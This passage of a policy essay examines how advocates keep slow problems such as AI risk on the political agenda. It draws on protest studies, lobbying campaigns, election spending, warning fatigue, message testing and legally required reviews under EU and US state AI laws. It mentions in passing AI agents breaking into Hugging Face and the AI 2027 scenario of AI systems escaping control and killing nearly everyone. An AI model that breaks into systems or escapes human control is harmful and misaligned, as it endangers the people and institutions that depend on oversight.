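Most of the best studies of protest also concern a single day. Researchers compare places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home and falls on supportive and hostile towns alike. If the two groups later vote differently, the protest probably made the difference. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five studies that use this method. Rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in April 2009 lowered the Republican share of a later vote by about one percentage point. Rain on the first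 Earth Day, 22 April 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental protection in surveys between 1977 and 1993.

Dickens checked whether rain on other days gave the same results. It did not for those two protests, which is reassuring. For the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain a month before they began had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during them, so he left that study out of his overall estimate. He is about 90 per cent confident that protests work in some circumstances. He discloses that he has donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI.

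A well-attended first demonstration may leave behind a local group that holds meetings and writes to its representatives for years. The decades-long effect of one dry afternoon on Earth Day may therefore include the effects of many later reminders that nobody recorded, so it is weaker evidence against the need for repetition than it seems.

Valentim's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes* examines the effect of repeated protest, using the Fridays for Future climate protests that schoolchildren held in Germany from late 2018. It compares the change in the Green Party's vote in places with and without protests. Exposure to protests raised the Green vote, and repeated exposure raised it further. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), local protests raised the Green vote share in the 2021 election by 2.16 per cent, and each additional protest raised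 it by roughly 0.5 per cent. Climate Emergency Fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that protest works, and Valentim's paper was still in revision for a journal when he listed it on his website.

The comparison removes any lasting difference between a university town and a farming district, but it can't fully remove a difference that was already growing, for example if young Green voters were moving into the places where protests were most frequent. The ifo Institute's *Climate Protests Helped the Greens in Germany's 2019–2021 Elections* reports on a separate study of the same movement, which used mobile phone data to estimate how many people took part. The study attributes 0.45 of the 6.3 points that the Greens gained in elections from 2019 to 2021 to the protests, so about 93 per cent of the gain had other causes. It also found that individual protests led local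 newspapers to cover the climate more and politicians to post about it more often, which is closer to what an advocate for a slow problem needs.

Unlike a message, a protest also shows how many people care. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested only messages. Its 2,588 participants read either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and the researchers followed them for up to ten weeks. Three messages made the persuasion last longer, but only in the short term. Repetition seems to need to continue to have an effect, and the advantage is lost if the campaign stops.

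None of these studies tested what professional campaigners do most, which is meeting the same politicians every few months for years. The only evidence on that comes from histories of particular campaigns.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. It wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Armed forces can give up that control one function at a time, so the campaign has had to hold governments' attention without a single date when the danger begins.

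It did so largely through regular diplomatic meetings. In 2014 governments began yearly discussions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of experts took over in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Each meeting required foreign ministries to state a position and gave campaigners a reason to visit them beforehand.

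The same forum gave opponents an easy way to resist, because it works by consensus. At the convention's 2021 review conference, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that did not. Opponents could block negotiations by withholding agreement while continuing to attend, without having to win the argument.

Supporters then also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. It passed a first resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The resolutions were not binding, but they showed how few governments openly opposed the idea. Meanwhile, the Geneva experts had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for the next review conference, in November 2026. Decisions there also required consensus, so one government could block a treaty, and even a decision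 to negotiate would only have started the work.

The campaign against landmines suggests that campaigners can seek a treaty elsewhere when that forum fails them. In 1996 a review conference of the same convention agreed on rules that campaigners thought far too weak. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed one in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Governments could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way, but the countries most likely to build those weapons might also stay out.

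The campaign has kept its subject on the agenda through many changes of government, while slow problems usually don't get such lasting attention. It has had much less success in getting a rule adopted, and armed forces kept developing autonomous weapons throughout. Some of the attention would probably have come anyway, since drones in Ukraine made the subject hard to ignore. It is hard to say how much, because there is no comparable weapon that nobody campaigned about.

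### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, write to British parliamentarians to ask for a meeting. At the meeting, they explain the risk and ask the parliamentarian to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

The available figures come from ControlAI. Leticia García, who works there, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and May 2025, including some in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025 the group counted more than 100 supporters of its statement. That is roughly 7 per cent of the about 1,500 members of the two chambers at Westminster, or somewhat less if the count included members of other legislatures.

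García's account suggests that many of these politicians had never discussed the subject with anyone who worked on it. That makes the early support easier to believe, and it fits the Harvard survey, in which newcomers' views changed most. But politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the letter, and signing a statement requires little of them. When ControlAI announced its hundred supporters, the government had still not introduced the rules on powerful AI models that the Labour Party had promised before the 2024 election.

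ControlAI could test fairly cheaply how well its briefings work. From 200 parliamentarians it has not yet approached, it could choose 100 at random to contact this year and leave the rest until next year. It could then count how often each group asked ministers about AI, keeping those who refused a meeting in the first group. If the first group asked 40 questions and the second 38, the meetings would have done little. If the first group asked 80 and the second 38, the difference would be hard to explain any other way.

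Even successful briefings have to be repeated, because politicians leave office. More than half of the members elected to the House of Commons in 2024 had not sat there before. A campaign that had briefed every member in 2023 would have had to start over with most of the House a year later.

### Access and election money

Companies also visit politicians, and more often than campaigners do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The count doesn't show what anyone agreed to, and officials need to talk to the industries they regulate, but they may hear the case against a rule seven times as often as the case for it.

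Money can buy some of this access. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this with an American campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting with local supporters. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were political donors, and senior officials from those offices were three to four times more likely to attend.

In the 2026 midterm elections, two groups spent heavily on candidates because of AI. Public First, which has money from Anthropic and from people concerned about AI safety, wants stricter oversight. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit gives these figures, of which the spending by Public First is the group's own:

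| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Share elected | 59% | 85% |

Two of Leading the Future's contests still had no declared winner at that point. Its higher success rate is very weak evidence that its spending worked, because many of its candidates stood in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, should expect 42 winners even if its money changes nothing. Public First's figures are no easier to interpret, since nobody knows how many of its ten would have won anyway.

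Research on campaigning gives some reason to doubt that many would have lost. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice in general elections. Campaigning seems to matter more in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. The year's best-known AI contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to support him and he still lost, so money alone cannot have decided even this race.

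The victory also had other drawbacks. According to NDTV Profit, it mobilised advocates of AI safety. After OpenAI employees protested, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October.

Winners do not always do what their backers want either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Public First may have gained more from two of its ten winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Both had written major state AI laws, so they enter Congress with proposals they already know how to defend, much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

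Campaign spending can also influence legislators in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may quietly decide to work on something other than AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects the opposite. He told reporters that members would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Both could be true of different members, and watching who introduces AI bills over the next two years, and who stops, would help show how they responded.

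Opponents have another advantage, because they need to stop a bill at only one step. A federal bill has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a veto. If its supporters had a 60 per cent chance at each step, and the steps were independent, the bill would become law about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Leading the Future's spokesman himself cited the 60-vote requirement after the election. The odds are worse for a slow problem, because a two-year delay does not hurt the opponents, while the dependence continues to grow.

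### When advocates run short of money

Campaign groups depend on the attention they try to create. Meyer and Imig (1993), in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, describe a cycle in which a problem arouses concern, people protest or experts object, and the news media take it up. Donations and members follow, and new groups form. Each group then tries to establish a speciality that distinguishes it from its allies. When the government acts or the public loses interest, money becomes scarce and some groups shrink or close.

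Meyer and Imig argue that as resources shrink, the surviving groups tend to moderate their aims to keep donors and access to legislators, and lose touch with the ordinary supporters who made them worth listening to. Other groups switch to a subject that attracts more money. Common Cause, which campaigned for honest government, took up the issue of nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, when public interest in it was high, and grew as a result.

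Their own data are the founding dates of 196 American groups that worked on poverty, civil rights, animal rights, child welfare or consumer protection. The dates cluster, and 68 per cent of the groups began after 1965, when the federal government was expanding its social programmes. The method may explain part of this pattern, because the groups came from directories, and most groups that opened in 1920 and closed in 1950 were no longer listed in 1989. Founding dates also do not measure budgets. The cycle is therefore a reasonable description of what happens to advocates' money, but the evidence for it is only indirect.

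Advocacy groups can still raise money when attention fades, because people also give when they feel threatened. American environmental groups gained members in the early 1980s when the Reagan administration's policies alarmed their supporters. Leading the Future's attack on Bores seems to have had a similar effect on its opponents.

Many AI governance groups are vulnerable to this cycle because they rely on a handful of wealthy donors. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, ran out of money in 2025, during the turn to competitiveness and about a year before the break-ins made Congress receptive. Its contacts and half-finished bills would have been most useful in the autumn of 2026. Donors who want a proposal to be ready when politicians become receptive have to fund it through the years when it looks like a waste.

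### More advocates or more researchers

The Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that the field had its priorities wrong. He estimated in 2025 that American AI governance employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He was not a neutral judge, since he led an advocacy organisation that had just lost its funding. The two kinds of work also overlap, since a researcher who briefs a committee is doing some of each.

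Supporters of more campaigning say the main obstacle is no longer a lack of ideas, because companies and governments have not adopted many precautions that specialists already recommend. Another long report will not change that if ministers do not read it. They also argue that politicians take a concern seriously when several independent people raise it, so donors are wrong to reject a group because another already covers the same institution. Donors fund research more readily because a disappointing paper only wastes some money, while a clumsy campaign may turn an issue into a partisan dispute.

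The best argument against such campaigns is that a law is hard to withdraw, so advocates who succeed with a poor proposal may do more harm than those who fail. Leicht criticised the California bill's advocates for pushing for rules too early and leaving their opponents better organised.

The Brazilian experiment supports both sides. The mayors sent reminder letters only because somebody told them about research showing that the letters worked. How to divide money between advocacy and research depends on the problem. For the danger of losing control of powerful systems, proposals such as independent evaluation and incident reporting have existed for years, and more people to explain them would probably help. For the loss of skill in institutions, nobody has yet shown that a planted-error test works in a real office or what a ministry should do about a bad result. Advocates who met a minister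 now would have little to propose, so the next hire should probably be someone who can run the test in one office and publish the results.

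## How repeated warnings lose force or change their message

Suppose someone runs the planted-error test in one benefits office and publishes the results every year. By the fifth report, many readers may pay less attention because they have seen the first four, or because nothing terrible has happened since. Researchers call this warning fatigue. The campaigner may then try to regain readers' attention by tying her message to current news, and end up with a law that does nothing for caseworkers.

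### False alarms and tornado deaths

Tornadoes offer some of the best evidence on false alarms, because people soon know whether a warning was right. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but this share, the false-alarm ratio, varies across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower ratios, allowing for other differences such as tornado strength and how much notice people had.

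Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives simply by giving up warning time to reduce false alarms, or the reverse. Advocates face a similar choice, because waiting for better evidence that an office is losing its skills leaves the ministry less time to act.

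Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,000 people in twelve south-eastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to each county's record of warnings. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

The survey relied on people's memories of what they had done, whereas data on deaths do not. The false-alarm ratio also had limited variation across the survey's respondents, because about 30 per cent of them lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. But respondents' beliefs about the ratio bore no relation to the real one, which makes it harder to see how the ratio could have changed their behaviour. An earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues review, suggests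 that it still could, because the real ratio predicted whether people acted even though it did not predict what they believed about false alarms. Some false-alarm effect therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

It is harder to say what this means for AI. People can respond to a tornado warning at once by doing something simple, but a minister responding to a report on caseworkers' skills would have to spend money for years, and no particular day would show whether the warning was false.

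### Why survival does not refute a warning

The political scientist John Mueller complains in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) that some warnings about AI cannot be proved wrong. In September 2026 people were discussing a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. If humanity still exists in 2036, he writes, the forecasters can claim to have been "90 percent right". He contrasts them with Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war and lost credibility as the years passed without one.

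A short calculation shows how much survival should count. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to believe two forecasters, one who puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent. The decade passes safely. The first forecaster had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent, so the reader's confidence in the first should fall from 50 per cent to

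0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 47 per cent

If the first forecaster had instead put the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, as Morgenthau more or less did, a safe decade should reduce the reader's confidence in him to about 1 per cent. The same decade would be only very weak evidence against a forecast of a one-in-ten risk.

Even a forecaster who gives only a modest probability of catastrophe may lose credibility, because many listeners forget the percentage and remember only that somebody said AI would kill everyone. They also judge warnings as a group. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as catastrophes that were supposed to destroy civilisation, and notes that civilisation is still here. A listener who has lived through several such warnings has some reason to discount the next one.

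But this record is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a warning that came true. Some dangers also shrank partly because people acted on warnings, as when governments moved nuclear tests underground. Palladium itself accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

A campaigner worried about a slow problem can avoid some of this trouble by making a smaller forecast that could turn out wrong. She might predict that caseworkers who now catch 78 of 100 planted errors will catch fewer than 70 in two years. If they still catch 78, she will have to admit she expected too fast a decline, but if they catch 65, the minister will have more reason to believe her next forecast.

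### The charge that AI researchers cried wolf

Critics say that people who warn about advanced AI have lost their credibility by announcing for years that human-level AI or disaster was close. The dates have passed, they argue, and people may now ignore warnings of a real emergency. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes this case in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, and it carries more weight because he wants society to work much harder on AI safety. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of such "doomers" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus argues that exaggerated claims gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they had to have the technology.

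Other critics come from opposite sides of the debate over regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed with Sacks about Clark's motives but wrote that Sacks believed the predictions of destruction and mass unemployment had been wrong. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI's harms, Jones (2026) argued that companies warn of mass job losses and loss of control to make their products sound powerful, and that neither has happened.

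Some forecasts with specific deadlines were wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was not true of the software industry as a whole.

Other forecasts underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a top score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the actual top score was about 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI an average chance of 8.6 per cent of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with outstanding records gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

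*AI 2027* is the most useful test of the cry-wolf charge because it was meant as a warning and gave dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent around the end of 2027, and in one of its two endings they kill nearly everyone. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

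At that pace, an event set 32 months after publication in the scenario would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in spring 2029 instead of late 2027. This estimate is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research. The authors also assessed their own predictions, and 2025 was the easiest year to predict. Still, being too fast by about a third does not make the whole forecast wrong.

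The graded forecasts mostly concern what AI can do, and even accurate ones don't settle whether it will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The critics are right that nobody has shown the forecasts of extinction to be accurate. However, in October 2026, three months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Jones wrote that fears of losing control had not come true. Marcus also reprinted a passage from summer 2025 in which he was "hard-pressed to find any domain in which LLMs truly act autonomously". (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Both sides would be easier to believe if they published predictions with dates and later graded them.

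### When a campaign borrows a popular issue

Advocates can avoid repeating an unpopular warning by attaching it to a subject people already care about. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that they often lose control of the policy when they do this. Once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians connect it to whatever they were already fighting about, such as the cost of living or the power of large corporations. Support for a measure then depends on the state of the economy and the standing of the party behind it, and depends little on whether the measure would work.

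The 2026 elections fit part of this account. Besides the advertisements about data centres, ynet counts 387 that directly attacked the technology giants, which many politicians had targeted before they took up AI.

Leicht thinks that an issue's prominence is useful for blocking policies. A very mixed coalition defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws, and its members had to agree only on opposing it. They agree much less about what a new law should contain. For rules that need precision, such as those on the most capable models, he would rather have specialists and companies work out a compromise before the public takes an interest. Where a public fight is coming anyway, he advises advocates to develop good proposals early and get them to the politicians likely to lead it.

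Leicht admits that keeping an issue quiet delays the public's say, but he argues that elected officials may reasonably try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. Quiet negotiations also favour people who already have access, and companies usually have more of it than campaigners. Leicht replies that companies have a reason to compromise too, because refusing may bring them harsher rules later. That threat works only if somebody can make the issue prominent. Hardly any voters know about the loss of skill in a ministry, so a supplier of AI systems has little to fear from refusing to discuss it.

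### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend starting with harms that people can picture in their own lives. They argue that most people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. Worry about jobs or children could instead create public demand for broader rules on AI. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public interest in AI's risks.

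A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one had to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can pull down the average. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist did much worse than the other two. Respondents also only had to choose between sentences, not act on them. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. None of the six themes was about institutions losing the ability to work without AI. The closest was probably inequality, which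 also did poorly.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, reported on 3,467 adults who had read about different harms from AI. More than a quarter of them signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. In both studies, extinction was a weak way to mobilise the general public. The best alternative is less clear, since jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one.

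How a writer tells a story may matter as much as its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling narrative in the study was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. So a distant danger can hold people's interest if it happens to a particular person. A campaigner could describe one claimant whose unusual case no remaining caseworker understands, as long as the campaigner makes clear whether the claimant is real.

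Trippenbach and colleagues study what gets people to act, while Leicht considers how politicians respond to the resulting pressure. Both could be right. If environmental harm is the most effective message in Britain, the most successful AI campaign there may be about electricity and water, and its supporters will expect a law on those issues.

### A data-centre moratorium as a remedy for loss of control

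Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres until the government has safeguards in place. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a hostile newsletter article, presents it as a demand for state control. Leicht, who takes AI risk seriously, calls it "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". A moratorium deals directly with noise and electricity prices for people near a proposed site. How well it would protect against losing control of AI depends on how much it would slow the most capable systems and what people did with the extra time.

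Developers improve AI partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computers. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that a moratorium restricts only computing power, and that companies would build in other countries if the whole United States stopped. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so their combined effect grows ninefold, and that capability becomes dangerous at 81 times today's combined level.

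| What happens to construction | Combined growth each year | Time to reach the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| No moratorium | 3 × 3 = 9 times | 2 years |
| A moratorium, and much of it moves abroad | 2 × 3 = 6 times | About 2 years 5 months |
| It stops everywhere in the world | 1 × 3 = 3 times | 4 years |

With these invented numbers, a worldwide halt causes a delay of two years, and an American halt causes one of about five months. The real delay could be longer, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, or shorter, if companies moved more of their construction abroad.

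Five months might be worth having if a government used them to set up independent testing of powerful models. The moratorium's best feature is that lifting it depends on safeguards, which would give companies that want to build again a reason to accept them. But "safeguards" could mean many things. If voters joined the campaign because of their electricity bills, a politician could satisfy them with a rule that data centres must pay for their own power. The moratorium would then end, and many people would think Congress had dealt with AI.

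The moratorium would do even less about gradual loss of control in the ministry. A shortage of data centres might make AI more expensive, which would give employers some reason to keep their staff. But if the computing for one draft decision costs 10 cents and a caseworker's time costs 15 dollars, the AI system would still be far cheaper even if computing costs rose fivefold.

A campaign against data centres could still lead to better-aimed measures, because it brings together people who may later ask for more. Hiscott and Hendrycks do not know whether such measures would win wider support, but they note that some newly elected progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, already favour a pause in AI development itself. An advocate who joins the campaign for this reason should tell her allies early what she wants next, before a deal on electricity prices satisfies most of them and they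 leave.

### Spacing, new content and new messengers

Very little research tests how often to repeat a warning. Lim and colleagues found that people in counties with more tornado warnings were no less likely to act, which suggests that frequency alone may do limited harm. In the experiment with repeated climate messages, the benefit of repetition soon wore off. Neither result shows whether a minister should hear about caseworkers' skills every month or every year. A yearly report has the practical advantage of containing a new measurement each time, while a monthly one would mostly repeat the last.

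The case for new content is a little stronger. In laboratory experiments by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to treat roads before a possible freeze. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but stating the probability of freezing helped. A campaigner might likewise gain more from saying how likely a serious failure is than from holding back every uncertain warning. However, the participants were making quick decisions in a simulation, and the researchers could tell them the correct odds, which nobody knows in the ministry's case.

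Evidence conflicts on whether the messenger matters. In an online experiment on the environmental effects of AI, the economist Abel Brodeur and his colleagues found that negative messages raised support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

Yet in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, set off a large public debate by warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* asks why his posts had such an impact when the claims were "nothing new". A reply from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and agreed with Coxon, drew 37 million views, according to a screenshot in Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

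This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had stopped listening after a decade of similar warnings. Part of the explanation may be that Coxon gave up a job to speak, which neither the scientist nor the journalist in the experiment had done. But he also spoke less than two months after the first break-ins became public, and nobody can test whether a different messenger would have had the same effect that September. For the ministry, the nearest equivalent would be a senior caseworker who resigned and explained which claims her office could no longer decide without AI, though she could do that only once.

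## How laws and standing bodies keep an issue alive when interest falls

A standing obligation is a duty, set by law or by an organisation's own rules, to re-examine an issue at set dates whether or not anyone is interested. A law can make someone look at the same problem every year, whereas a senior caseworker can resign in protest only once. Downs noticed that the agencies governments create in a burst of public interest usually outlive it. Two political scientists later tried to measure how active governments stay in a policy area after such a burst.

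### Federal organisations after the peak

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) measures government attention by counting changes in US federal organisations. It records 2,071 changes between March 1933 and July 1982, taken from the government's official manual. Each was the creation of an organisation, its abolition, or its replacement by one or more others with a similar task. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, 61 per cent of the changes in defence came in the 1940s, and 67 per cent of those in environmental policy came in the 1970s.

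In the five policy areas with a reported comparison, activity remained 66 per cent higher on average after the peak decade than it had been before. The comparison excludes areas that peaked in the 1930s or 1970s because the data did not cover the periods both before and after the peak.

The average is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's table puts education's peak in the 1970s, which leaves no later decade to compare. Transport had 59 changes in the 27 years before the 1960s and 22 in the twelve and a half years after, so its yearly rate fell slightly. The rate for housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five areas averaged, also fell. The Cold War kept defence and foreign affairs active. The best remaining example is welfare, where the yearly rate roughly doubled after the 1960s.

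Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks in organisational activity with 79 Gallup polls that asked for the country's most important problem, and this result may matter more for slow problems. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity and public concern peaked in the same decade. In four others, including the environment, organisational activity peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where it peaked first. Governments were therefore often busiest with a subject when public concern had begun to fall.

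Peters and Hogwood start from the fact that once an issue has an agency, nobody has to keep proving that it deserves the government's time. The agency has a budget to defend and staff whose jobs depend on the issue. The people it serves have benefits to lose, and officials often have to consult them before changing anything. Suppose a government set up an inspectorate of 40 people to test whether benefits offices could still work without AI. Even in a year when no newspaper mentioned the subject, its staff would work on it full time, and their director would have to explain the results when she asked for next year's money.

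The same motive is a reason for caution, because an inspectorate whose budget depends on a problem is unlikely to say that the problem has gone away. It may therefore draw some attention away from hospitals or flood defences that need it more.

Organisational change is also a rough measure of attention. It includes moving an office to another department even if its work stays the same, but misses changes in an agency's work that leave its structure intact, as when the Army Corps of Engineers began to take environmental damage seriously. It also counts abolishing an agency as activity, so a burst of closures could be mistaken for continued interest. This is partly offset by Peters and Hogwood's finding that new organisations also tended to be more common after the peak. But their figures cover whole decades, so they cannot show how long an agency keeps an issue alive after a particular scare.

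### A yearly review in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and lists others as high-risk, which gives providers and users of those systems extra duties. The Act's review clause, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 112*, sets deadlines for the Commission, the EU's executive body. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether the list of banned uses or the high-risk list needs to change, and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas. The first review of the entire Act is due by 2 August 2029.

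The clause sets no penalty for a late report. Parliament could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but a court could only order the Commission to produce a report, and a superficial one might satisfy the order.

The first yearly review under the AI Act shows how slowly legally required reviews can work. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials had consulted member states in spring 2025, received 547 responses to a public consultation that closed that July, and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents, none later than May 2025. Most of the evidence was therefore at least ten months old on publication.

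Most of the governments consulted saw no need to change the lists yet, because the rules had barely begun to apply. But officials did identify a possible gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Seven weeks later, EU lawmakers signed the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that bans both kinds of system from 2 December 2026 and refers to the duty to keep the list under review.

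Because of the duty to review, officials had examined the gap and lawmakers had an accepted reason to reopen a list they had agreed on only two years earlier. The review was probably not the main cause of the ban, since lawmakers were already negotiating the amending law and apps that "undress" people in photographs had spread widely.

### Reports and audits in American states

In September 2025 California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on the most capable AI models. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. The law also sets recurring duties for state officials.

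| Who must act | What they must do | When | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Publish any major change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Large developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose | Up to $1 million per violation |
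| Office of Emergency Services | Report to the legislature and governor on serious safety incidents | Yearly from 2027 | None named |
| Attorney General | Report to them on employees' warnings | Yearly from 2027 | None named |
| Department of Technology | Advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered | Yearly, by 1 January, from 2027 | None named |

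The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer just above the threshold, and 0.002 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The law also sets no separate penalty for skipping the yearly review, although a company that promised one in its framework could be fined for breaking that promise.

State officials risk embarrassment at most if they file a report late. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official register, lists due dates for the Department of Technology's report up to 2039 and gives no end date for the requirement. The entry also has a space for the filing date, so a reporter or campaigner can quickly see if the report is late. Listing these dates costs almost nothing, and the EU could do the same.

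Some of the reporting won't remind the public of the issue, because the developers' summaries are confidential and the state's yearly report on incidents will leave out company names. The summaries might still keep a few state officials informed, which matters if a committee suddenly wants advice.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside audits. Developers above the same revenue threshold must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules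 on what auditors can see and on publishing their results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

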